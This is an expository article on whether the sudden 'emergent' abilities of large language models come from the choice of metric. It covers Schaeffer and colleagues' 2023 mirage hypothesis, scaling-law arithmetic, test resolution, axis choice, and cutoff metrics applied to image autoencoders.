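# Producing apparent emergence in non-language models by choice of metric: the toy-task evidence and its limits

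## Emergent abilities and the claim that the metric creates them

An emergent ability of a language model is one that small models lack and larger models have. Language models are neural networks trained to continue text, and their size is usually given as the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined the term this way in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot of score against size, the score stays close to chance up to some threshold size and then rises well above chance. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University proposed that many of these sudden rises come from how the models' answers are scored. As part of their case, they produced similar rises in small image networks that in fact improve gradually.

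Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) separates two properties that the definition of emergence combines. Sharpness is the seemingly instantaneous change from absent to present. Unpredictability means that the change occurs at a seemingly unforeseeable model size. A curve can have one property without the other. Someone who knows the rule that generates a steep rise can predict it, and a slow drift can still surprise people who fitted a line to its first half. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a wider sense of predictability, which means foreseeing all the abilities that such models could ever develop. The dispute over metrics concerns only the narrower question of which abilities a model of a given size will have.

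The standard example of an emergent ability is three-digit addition by the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI drew 2,000 random problems, put a few solved examples before each one, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a hockey stick. Every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, the 13-billion model scored 8%, and the 175-billion model scored 80%. The steep part of the curve lies between the last two models, which differ more than thirteenfold in size and have no model between them. The 13-billion model's 8% is about 160 correct sums, well above zero.

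Scores on multiple-choice tests follow a similar curve but start higher because of guessing, which yields 25% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Ganguli and colleagues report that DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, while the largest, with 280 billion, reached 60%.

Only a minority of tasks show such jumps. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, and Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that its creators found "breakthroughs" on about 5% of the tasks. On others, performance improved smoothly or did not improve at all. The model size at which a jump occurs also depends on the model family, a set of models that share a design and training method but differ in size. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, Wei and colleagues put the jump at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. They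 warned against treating such a number as a fixed property of the ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, another Google model, beat chance, while much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not.

### Test loss and its regular decline

The jumps puzzled researchers because the general quality of language models improves regularly. Developers measure that quality by test loss, the model's error on text it did not see in training. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

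Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power law with the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. Some of the trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. For a model with N parameters the simplest form is

L(N) = (c/N)^a

where c and a are positive constants that researchers fit to the family. Each doubling of N then multiplies the loss by the same factor, which is about 0.93 if a is 0.1, and the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Later researchers often add a constant for irreducible loss, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes, because text is never wholly predictable and even a perfect model would make some errors. The law is an observed regularity. Why cross-entropy follows it was still unclear according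 to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

A scaling law for average loss does not predict when a model will learn to add, because addition problems are a tiny fraction of all text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that a model can consistently fail at a task that a model of five or ten times the scale, trained in the same way, does well.

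*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) measured GPT-3 models' loss on the correct answers to arithmetic problems and to a single question about the first and second presidents of the United States. The loss improved smoothly with model size, yet the answers went through recognisable phases. On the presidents question, tiny models gave the right names no significant probability, larger ones put most of their weight on George Washington for both presidents, and only still larger models answered both parts correctly. The probability of a right answer can therefore rise steadily while the answer a user would see changes abruptly from wrong to right.

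### Hard and soft metrics

A metric is the rule that turns a model's output into a number. A hard metric gives each answer, or each group of answers, only 0 or 1. A soft metric gives graded credit. Four of them recur in the literature on emergence:

- Exact match (hard) gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. For 123 + 456, the answers 578 and 12 both score 0.
- Multiple-choice grade (hard) gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. With two options, a probability of 0.49 on the correct one scores 0 and a probability of 0.51 scores 1.
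- The Brier score (soft), for a question with two outcomes, is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct one. The same move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes it from 0.26 to 0.24, where lower is better.
- Squared error (soft) is the squared difference between an output value and the true value. If a pixel has a true brightness of 0.8, an output of 0.6 has an error of 0.04 and an output of 0.7 has an error of 0.01.

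Cross-entropy is also a soft metric. Schaeffer and colleagues use slightly different terms. They call exact match "nonlinear" because the average score on a long answer does not rise in proportion to the accuracy on each token, and they call multiple-choice grade "discontinuous" because it is a step function.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example of how a threshold metric produces a jump. A model's underlying score z grows with the logarithm of its size, and the benchmark reports 1 when z exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose z gains one point for every tenfold increase in size and crosses the threshold at 10 billion parameters. A model with 9 billion then scores 0 and a model with 11 billion scores 1, although their underlying scores differ by less than a tenth of a point. A real benchmark averages over many questions of varying difficulty, so its score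 rises over a range of model sizes instead of jumping at one. The rise is steep if most of the questions cross the threshold at nearly the same model size.

### The 2023 hypothesis

Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, began to have doubts during a lecture on emergent abilities, when he noticed that many of them seemed to appear with a few particular scoring methods. This account comes from *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

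Srivastava and colleagues had already observed in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), which introduced BIG-Bench, that accuracy on a task can appear to improve abruptly when cross-entropy does not, and had discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they also noted that some abrupt jumps disappeared under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues then made the same comparison on six BIG-Bench tasks and also found that cross-entropy improved among small models whose ordinary scores were still close to chance.

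Wei and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. They wrote that a lack of partial credit does not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become good, and that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. They also could not use the smooth loss to predict the model size at which the ordinary score would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues have a reply on classification, since multiple-choice grade is itself a step function and can produce a jump even without a long answer. The point about intermediate steps is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the quality of the solution itself rather than how it is scored.

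Schaeffer and colleagues added a definite hypothesis with testable predictions. They propose that the error per token falls smoothly with model size and that, for a fixed task, model family and set of outputs, a sharp rise in score appears mainly because the chosen metric distorts this error. Too small a test can exaggerate the sharpness. The smallest difference in score it can show is one divided by the number of test items, so a model that succeeds less often than that will probably look wholly incapable. Having few large models in the sample sharpens the curve further, as with the gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters in GPT-3. If the hypothesis is right, the rise is also predictable, since anyone who knows the metric and the underlying trend can work out roughly where it will come.

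In publicity for the paper, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper itself claims less. He and his co-authors write that nothing in it should be taken to mean that large language models cannot display emergent abilities, and that their message concerns some of the abilities already claimed.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" offers three lines of evidence that the choice of metric can create apparent emergence. First, rescoring GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers with a graded metric replaced the jumps with gradual improvement. Second, more than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench appear under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match. Third, scoring image networks with hard metrics that the researchers chose themselves produced curves resembling the published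 ones for language models.

The researchers chose vision models because they knew of no reported abrupt transitions in those models' capabilities. If a strict metric is enough to create a jump, it should create one there too. They tested three kinds of network. The first was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They counted a reconstruction as a success only when its error fell below a chosen cutoff. The other two, a convolutional network (a standard design for images) and a Transformer (the design behind most language models), classified handwritten characters. These networks got credit only when they classified every image in a group correctly.

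Stanford HAI is only partly right that emergence is absent in vision because vision researchers do not use the harsh metrics of language research. Ordinary classification accuracy scores each image 0 or 1, which makes it as harsh as multiple-choice grade, yet in these networks its average still rises gradually with size. The sharper curves appeared only when the researchers required several correct answers at once or applied a cutoff they had defined for the purpose.

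The question matters for safety because, as Ganguli and colleagues warn, a dangerous capability that appears only above a certain size would be missing from every smaller model developers had tested. If the capability instead grows gradually but a strict metric hides the growth, a better metric could give developers warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases, but that other sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics.

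### Model size and training time

A single model can also improve suddenly during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on small, algorithmically generated datasets. In some cases, performance on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect. This could happen long after the network had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training examples without learning the general pattern. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

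Commentators sometimes compare grokking with emergent abilities, and Schaeffer and colleagues list the differences in an appendix. Studies of grokking mostly follow one model through training, whereas studies of emergent abilities compare models of different sizes. Grokking is also by definition a gap between performance on training data and on test data, and claims about emergent abilities do not normally include separate curves for the two. Finally, researchers mostly study grokking on toy algorithmic tasks in small networks, and emergent abilities on language benchmarks in large ones. This last difference reflects what researchers have chosen to study more than a difference in principle, since Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and could also eliminate it on algorithmic data.

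A jump during training therefore does not establish a jump across model sizes. If every model in a family groks before its training ends, final scores are flat across sizes, and the jump appears only in the training curves. If training ends before the smaller models grok, final scores jump at some size, and longer training might move that jump or remove it.

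## Why an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises

An all-or-nothing score gives a model credit only if every item in a group is right, for example every digit of a sum. Exact match is the most common such score in tests of language models. To explain how an all-or-nothing score can produce a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues use a short mathematical model that derives a network's loss from its size, the probability of getting a single token right from the loss, and the score from that probability.

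### From loss to score

The starting point is the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues for the loss per token of a model with N parameters, in a slightly different notation:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The exponent α is negative here, so (N/c)^α equals (c/N)^a, where a = |α|. The constant c is the size at which the loss is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and do not require the loss to have this form.

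The second step turns the loss back into the probability of a correct token by reversing the logarithm in cross-entropy:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, the loss approaches 0 and p approaches 1.

For the third step, suppose an answer consists of L tokens (L stands for length). If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

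all-or-nothing score = p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

The score therefore depends on the total loss over the answer, which is the loss per token times the answer's length L. A total loss of 10 gives a score of 0.00005, 5 gives 0.007, 1 gives 0.37 and 0.1 gives 0.90. Halving the total loss from 10 to 5 is a large improvement, but both scores look like zero on a plot with a linear scale.

For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues use a soft metric called token edit distance. It is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the target. If the output has the right length and the only errors are wrong tokens, the expected distance is about

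edit distance = L(1 − p)

This distance falls in a straight line as p rises. The paper's appendix defines ε as the probability of an error but mistakenly writes the distance as L(1 − ε), which would give a perfect model the worst possible result. The researchers clearly mean Lε, which matches the formula in their main text.

The formula is also only approximate. Additions and deletions can raise the distance, as the appendix notes, but they can also lower it. If the target is 12345 and the output is 23451, all five positions are wrong, but deleting the final 1 and adding a 1 at the front corrects the output in two edits.

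### The independence assumption

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but defend the approximation by arguing that its curves resemble the published ones. They also concede that the probability of an error varies between tokens.

Both simplifications, independent errors and equally hard problems, tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppose a model gets 80% of the digits right in five-digit answers. If its errors are independent, it gets 0.8^5, or 33%, of the answers right. If the errors cluster so that every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, it gets 80% of the answers right, the same as its accuracy per digit. Mixing easy and hard problems also raises the all-or-nothing score. If the model gets every digit right on half the problems and 60% of the digits right on the other half, with independent errors, its accuracy per digit is still 80%, but it answers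 54% of the problems correctly.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoid assuming that tokens are independent. They multiply the probabilities of each token given the correct tokens before it, which gives the exact chance that the model generates that sequence. To get back to a simple power law, they still have to assume that the loss falls at the same rate for every token in the answer. They also point out that a model can often write the same answer as several different token sequences, so the probability of any one sequence understates the chance of success. GPT-4's vocabulary, for instance, allows at least three sequences for "123".

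exp(−loss) is the probability that a model outputs the correct token when it samples from its own distribution. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.28, the model will always output it when every alternative is less probable, and never when any alternative is more probable.

In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often the correct token ranks first for 24 models from four families, on four datasets. The negative logarithm of this rate also fell as a power law with model size, so the formula keeps its form under greedy decoding. They then measured how often the correct token was among a model's top candidates at several consecutive positions. The results closely followed the one-token rate raised to the power of the number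 of tokens. The independence assumption therefore appears to cause little error in ordinary prediction. Arithmetic could be different, because one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

### A worked example

Take α = −1/2 and answers of five tokens. Each fourfold increase in N then halves the loss.

| Model size | Loss per token | One token right (p) | All five right (p^5) | Expected edit distance |
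|---|---|---|---|---|
| c/4 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 4.3 |
| c | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 4c | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 16c | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 64c | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

Between c/4 and c, the edit distance falls by more than one token, while the all-or-nothing score gains less than one percentage point. Between 16c and 64c, the edit distance falls by only half a token, but the all-or-nothing score gains 25 percentage points. Most of the improvement appears at opposite ends of the range under the two metrics, although both score the same outputs.

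In relative terms, the all-or-nothing score grows fastest where its curve looks flat. It increases about 150-fold in the first step and less than twofold in the last. A plot with a logarithmic vertical axis would show the early growth.

In this model, each metric can be calculated from the other. An average edit distance of d corresponds to an exact-match score of (1 − d/L)^L, so a researcher could measure the edit distance of small models, extend the trend and convert it into a forecast of exact match. This relationship can fail on real tasks. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a preliminary analysis of a BIG-Bench task in which models unscramble words. Edit distance correlated only weakly with exact match, and above a certain amount of training computation it hardly differed between the three groups of questions in the analysis.

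### What a longer answer does to the curve

Writers often say that longer answers make the rise sharper. Boaz Barak illustrates this with coins in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. As the chance of heads on each coin increases, the chance that all the coins come up heads increases much more abruptly. With 100 coins, a 90% chance of heads on each gives a 0.003% chance of all heads. A 99% chance gives 37%, and a 99.9% chance gives 90%. Yue and colleagues likewise write that more tokens sharpen the transition.

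The coin curve has p on its horizontal axis. A plot of emergent abilities has model size there, usually on a logarithmic scale, and this changes the result. Write x for ln N and a for the absolute value of α. The all-or-nothing score is then

p^L = exp(−L × e^(−a(x − ln c)))

Because L equals e^(ln L), it can move into the inner exponent:

p^L = exp(−e^(−a(x − ln c − ln(L)/a)))

This is the curve for a single token with ln(L)/a subtracted from x. Requiring L correct tokens instead of one therefore shifts the curve to the right by ln(L)/a without changing its shape. A model needs L^(1/a) times as many parameters to reach the same score. In the worked example that factor is 5^2 = 25. A model of size c has a 37% chance of getting one token right, and a model 25 times larger has the same chance of getting five right.

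The maximum slope does not depend on answer length either. If T is the total loss over the answer, the slope of the score against x is a × T × e^(−T). This peaks at a/e when T = 1, where the score is 37%. In the worked example, the score rises by about 25 percentage points per fourfold increase in size at the steepest part of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% takes a nearly 480-fold increase, whether the answer has one token or fifty.

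Biologists call this shape the Gompertz curve and use it to model the growth of plants, fish and tumours. *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth* gives the same point of fastest growth, 37% of the final size.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not state the shift or the constant slope, but both follow from their formulas. They write that a sharp and unpredictable ability appears on longer sequences when the size axis is logarithmic. The formulas suggest that this appearance comes instead from the limited range of sizes in any plot. In the table, the one-token curve is already at 0.14 for the smallest model, so most of its flat part lies to the left of the plot. Requiring five tokens brings the flat part and the upward bend at its end into view, and pushes much of the levelling-off out of view to the right. The visible part of the curve then looks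 like a long period of failure followed by a sharp rise.

A power law is not the only plausible assumption. Suppose that p instead follows a logistic curve, the symmetrical S-shape common in statistics:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x₀ is the point at which p is one half, and k sets the steepness. The maximum slope of p is 0.25k, and the maximum slope of p^L is k × (L/(L + 1))^(L + 1), which is 0.30k for two tokens, 0.33k for five and 0.35k for ten. The slope never exceeds k/e, or about 0.37k, for an answer of any length. This limit is 47% more than the maximum for a single token. As L grows, the curve also changes from the logistic shape towards the Gompertz shape. Richards' model, a growth curve described in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, covers the range between the same two shapes.

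Grouping can sharpen a curve much more if p does not slow down as it approaches 1. If p rose in a straight line against ln N until it reached 1, the slope of p^5 just before that point would be five times the slope of p. Barak's coin curve has this property because p is the horizontal axis. Under a power law, each tenfold reduction in the error rate requires multiplying model size by roughly the same factor, so moving from 99% to 99.9% takes about the same factor as moving from 90% to 99%. This slowdown cancels the extra sharpness. The power law that Yue and colleagues found for top-ranked tokens is evidence that p slows down this way in real models, at least on average text.

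GPT-3's results on three-digit addition give an idea of how much steepness the metric leaves unexplained. The formula implies that −ln(score) equals L × (N/c)^α, so L and c cancel when one model's value is divided by another's. GPT-3 scored 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, which gives values of 2.53 and 0.22. This 11-fold fall for a 13.5-fold increase in size requires α to have a magnitude of about 0.93. Yue and colleagues found an exponent with a magnitude below 0.1 for the rate at which the correct token ranks first. With a magnitude of 0.1, the same increase in size would add less than 10 percentage points to the score, for an answer of any length.

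If the model describes addition at all, the loss on the digits of a sum must fall with a far larger exponent than the loss on average text. This is compatible with the hypothesis of Schaeffer and colleagues, which requires only that the error per token falls smoothly on the task. But most of the steepness would then come from fast improvement on single digits, and the metric would mainly account for the delay and the long flat part before the rise. The figure of 0.93 is rough because it rests on two scores and the independence assumption.

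### Irreducible loss and unequal tokens

The formula leaves out irreducible loss. If m is the irreducible loss per token, then

loss(N) = (N/c)^α + m

The all-or-nothing score becomes

p^L = e^(−mL) × exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

The second factor is the shifted curve from before. The first does not depend on N and sets a ceiling on the score. If m is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.90 for a one-token answer, 0.61 for five tokens and 0.14 for twenty. The maximum slope shrinks by the same factor, so with a longer answer the score now rises later, less steeply and to a lower ceiling.

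For arithmetic, m is plausibly zero, since a sum has one right answer. Hu and colleagues also assume that m is zero for any test item that a sufficiently capable model could pass. In a translation test, several wordings can be equally good, so m is unlikely to be zero, and exact match with one reference text may stay low however large the model becomes.

Tokens can also improve at different rates. Hu and colleagues plot ln(−ln(score)) against ln N, where the basic formula gives a straight line with slope −a, and a longer answer moves the line up without changing its slope. They prove that when the steps of a task have different exponents, the line bends so that improvement slows down. Progress is quick at first because some steps improve quickly, but later the slowest step limits the whole score. The maximum slope of the combined score also cannot exceed that of its fastest-improving step.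 The need to get several steps right therefore cannot explain growth that speeds up relative to the power law.

### Small tests

A small test adds to the impression of a jump because it cannot show small differences in score. In the worked example, the model of size c has a true score of 0.7%, so about half of all 100-trial tests would show no correct answers. The model of size c/4 would need around 66,000 trials for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

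A researcher who records 0 out of 100 for both models cannot tell them apart, or tell either from a model that is incapable of the task, because zero successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 3%. Edit distance would easily separate the two models on the same 100 answers, with averages of 4.3 and 3.2. This is partly because edit distance uses every token. With n answers of L tokens each, the resolution for the error per token is 1/(nL) instead of 1/n.

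Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's service, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They generated more test problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and on these larger tests every model scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing metric. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answer grew longer, as p^L predicts.

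Hu and colleagues increase resolution without adding problems. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until one or two of its answers pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. Small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000 on tasks where ordinary evaluation would record zero, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

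The largest model tested with PassUntil, with 2.4 billion parameters, answered correctly 0.26% of the time on Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that is a standard example of an emergent ability. At that rate, a single attempt at each of 100 questions would result in a score of zero about three times out of four. PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing succeeds often enough to hide small improvements.

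Resolution matters less for GPT-3's three-digit addition. A larger test might show growth among the smallest models, but it would not change the step from 8% to 80%.

### Few model sizes

The worked example also shows that having few large models in the sample can make the rise look sudden. If the models of size 4c and 16c are missing, the remaining scores are 0.00005, 0.007 and 0.54, and a line through them runs flat and then rises sharply. When the two missing scores, 0.08 and 0.29, are included, the climb looks gradual. Large models are expensive to train, so developers rarely train them at closely spaced sizes, and gaps are common where the score changes most. Of the GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query, the largest was 26 times the size of the second largest.

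Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, accepts part of this criticism. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he agrees that one extra parameter is unlikely to take a model from chance to 90% accuracy, and that a dense enough series of models might well give a smooth curve. But he argues that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extrapolating from the flat part would not have predicted the rise. He adds that some abilities are unpredictable even from models with half the computation.

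Under the p^L formula, the flat part can be used to predict the rise only if it is measured precisely enough. The two smallest models in the example have total losses of 10 and 5. Since the total loss halves with each fourfold increase in size, it should be 0.625 at 64c, which correctly predicts a score of 0.54. A researcher could make this forecast from the two small scores, 0.00005 and 0.007. If both scores are measured as 0, the forecast is impossible because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Wei's point is therefore right for scores that ordinary tests produce, but it would hold for perfectly measured scores only if the ability departed from the power law.

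Barak points out that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long series of correct steps, and that often nobody knows in advance how to break such a task into simpler parts. Developers may therefore be unable to predict which new tasks a model will solve, even if they can forecast its average loss exactly. Using the p^L formula requires knowing the number of steps and the loss on those particular steps, both of which are unusually easy to identify for addition.

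### The logarithmic axis

Other critics blame the horizontal axis. Plots of emergent abilities usually use a logarithmic scale for model size, so the distance from 1 to 10 billion parameters equals the distance from 10 to 100 billion. Mind Matters (2023) gave the example of a hypothetical model whose accuracy grows in direct proportion to its number of parameters. This growth is a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it looks flat at first and then curves steeply upward. Better Programming's *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs* makes a similar objection, that the logarithmic scale changes the spacing of the data points and therefore the shape on which claims of emergence rely. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) also connects the appearance of quick transitions with logarithmic axes, and describes improvement on most tasks as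 gradual.

Wei replies that the jump does not depend on the axis. He redrew one of the graphs from the 2022 paper with a linear axis, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained, though the graph was harder to read. He also argues that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers increase model sizes by multiplication. Google's PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

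Wei's redrawn graph counters the claim that every jump comes from the axis scale, but it doesn't settle individual cases. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, a straight line from zero to 80% at 175 billion parameters passes through 6% at 13 billion, close to the measured 8%. With so few models, the data cannot rule out growth roughly in proportion to size over that range. Proportional growth would still matter in practice, since a model ten times larger would score ten times as high.

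On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the p^L curve to the right without changing its slope. On a linear axis, it stretches the curve horizontally by a factor of L^(1/a), which divides the maximum slope by the same factor. In the worked example, the maximum slope on this axis is 25 times smaller for five tokens than for one. The five-token curve is steepest at about 2.8c, where the score is only 5%, and the gain per added parameter declines after that.

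Wei also considers a logarithmic vertical axis. Plotting the logarithm of the error rate barely changes the curve's shape, because a fall from 100% to 99% is tiny on that scale. Plotting the logarithm of the score would show the early growth, but models often score exactly zero on ordinary tests, and zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Schaeffer and colleagues could plot their GPT-3 results this way only after they had enlarged the tests enough for every model to get some answers right.

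## Reconstructing images under an error cutoff

Under a power law, an all-or-nothing score delays a rise without making it steeper. A cutoff metric, which counts an example as a success when its error falls below a chosen value, can turn the rise into a vertical step. Schaeffer and colleagues applied such a metric to networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. They made it discontinuous to show that scores other than accuracy can also produce an apparent emergent ability.

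### Autoencoders and the bottleneck

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This would be trivial if every number could pass straight through, so designers put a narrow layer, the bottleneck, in the middle. The encoder, the part before the bottleneck, reduces an image to as many numbers as the bottleneck has units. The decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers alone. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the squared difference between input and output.

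Wits University's *Encoder, bottleneck, decoder* demonstrates this with an image cut into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Each patch has 64 numbers, and a bottleneck of eight reduces these to eight. The demonstration uses principal component analysis, which finds and ranks the patterns along which data vary most. A linear autoencoder, whose units only add and scale their inputs, converges to the same solution.

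The linear case shows why the error falls gradually. Each extra unit lets the network keep the next pattern in the ranking. The squared error that remains on the training images is the total variance of the patterns left out, so each unit reduces the error by no more than the unit before it. The networks in the 2023 experiment were nonlinear and need not follow this rule exactly, but a wider bottleneck still lets them keep more of the image, so the design almost guarantees gradual improvement. Nothing similar guarantees that a language model's error on a particular task will fall smoothly as the model grows.

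### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Schaeffer and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single hidden layer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object. The hidden layer was the bottleneck. By varying its width they obtained networks of roughly 10,000 to 1 million parameters, and the mean squared error on test images fell smoothly as the bottleneck widened. They then defined a new score:

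Reconstruction_c = share of test images with ‖x − x̂‖² < c

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error between them, and c is the cutoff.

The researchers plotted this score for cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004 and reported a sharp and seemingly unpredictable ability to reconstruct images. They placed the published curve for Periodic Elements, a BIG-Bench task about the chemical elements, beside their plot. That curve covers language models with about 10 million to 100 billion parameters, and its normalised score axis is marked from 0 to 20. They describe the match between the two curves as qualitative.

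The axis for the autoencoders' score is marked only up to 0.4, so every network failed on more than half of the test images and had a median error above the cutoff. The rise looks more like a take-off because the plot ends while the score is still low, before any levelling-off could appear.

The two autoencoder plots also use different vertical axes, logarithmic for the mean squared error and linear for the share of successes. This does not explain the contrast between them, because on a linear axis an error that follows a power law falls fastest among the smallest networks and then levels off, which is the opposite of a late jump.

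The paper gives very little detail about how the researchers trained the autoencoders, and omits the bottleneck widths, the length of training and the number of runs from different random starting points. Without results from repeated runs, a reader cannot judge how much of the curve's shape is due to chance.

The parameter counts allow an estimate of the bottleneck widths. A CIFAR-100 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If the networks took in all of them, each bottleneck unit had 3,072 weights from the input, 3,072 to the output and one bias (an added constant), and the output layer had another 3,072 biases. A network with one bottleneck unit would then have 9,217 parameters, and one with 162 units would have almost 1 million. The experiment probably used networks with about 1 to 160 bottleneck units.

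### What a cutoff of 0.004 means

Read literally, the formula sums the squared differences over the whole image. A total of 0.004 spread over 3,072 values would allow a typical error of only 0.0011 per value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, which are 0.0039 apart on that scale, so the network would have to get each value right to within about a third of a level. It could not plausibly do that from at most 160 or so numbers.

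The plotted errors make sense if they are instead averages per value. The axis for the mean squared error has marks at 0.1 and 0.01. If brightness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a network that output 0.5 everywhere would have an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, per value and a total of 256 over the image. The plotted range fits the average and is far from the total, so the cutoffs almost certainly apply to the average too. A cutoff of 0.004 would then allow a typical error of 0.063, or about 16 brightness levels, and a cutoff of 0.003 would allow about 14.

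It is unknown whether a cutoff of 0.003 or 0.004 matters to a person looking at the picture. Schaeffer and colleagues write in their limitations that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. If viewers do accept errors up to a certain size and reject larger ones, a cutoff at that size would measure something real, but the paper doesn't justify either of its cutoffs this way.

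### The spread of errors across images

The average score over many images jumps only if most of them cross the cutoff at nearly the same network size, as with the questions in a benchmark. The score therefore rises more sharply when the errors vary less between images.

A continuous metric has no such cutoff, and *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that it preserves gradual change. But a continuous metric can still be very steep, so the plot may look abrupt.

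A worked example shows how much the spread matters. Suppose that the errors of one network follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their natural logarithms follow the usual bell curve. Let m be the median error and s the standard deviation of the logarithms. The share of images below the cutoff is then

share = Φ(ln(c/m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s = 0.25, about two thirds of the images have errors within a factor of 1.3 of the median. With s = 1, that factor is 2.7.

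Suppose also that the median error falls tenfold between 10,000 and 1 million parameters, following a power law with an exponent of 1/2. A cutoff of 0.004 then gives the following scores.

| Parameters | Median error | Share of successes, s = 0.25 | Share of successes, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 62,500 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| 250,000 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.76 |

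The median errors, the cutoff and the metric are the same in both columns. With the narrow spread, the score is almost zero for the first two networks and then climbs to nearly 100%. With the wide spread, it rises by about 20 to 25 percentage points at each step, so a metric that is discontinuous for each example does not necessarily produce a sharp jump in the average.

The maximum slope of the share against the logarithm of network size is about 0.4 × b/s, where b is the magnitude of the power law's exponent. Halving the spread s doubles the slope, and the curve approaches a vertical step as s approaches zero. In the example, raising the share from 10% to 90% takes a 3.6-fold increase in size with the narrow spread and a 170-fold increase with the wide one. The all-or-nothing score needed a nearly 480-fold increase for the same exponent.

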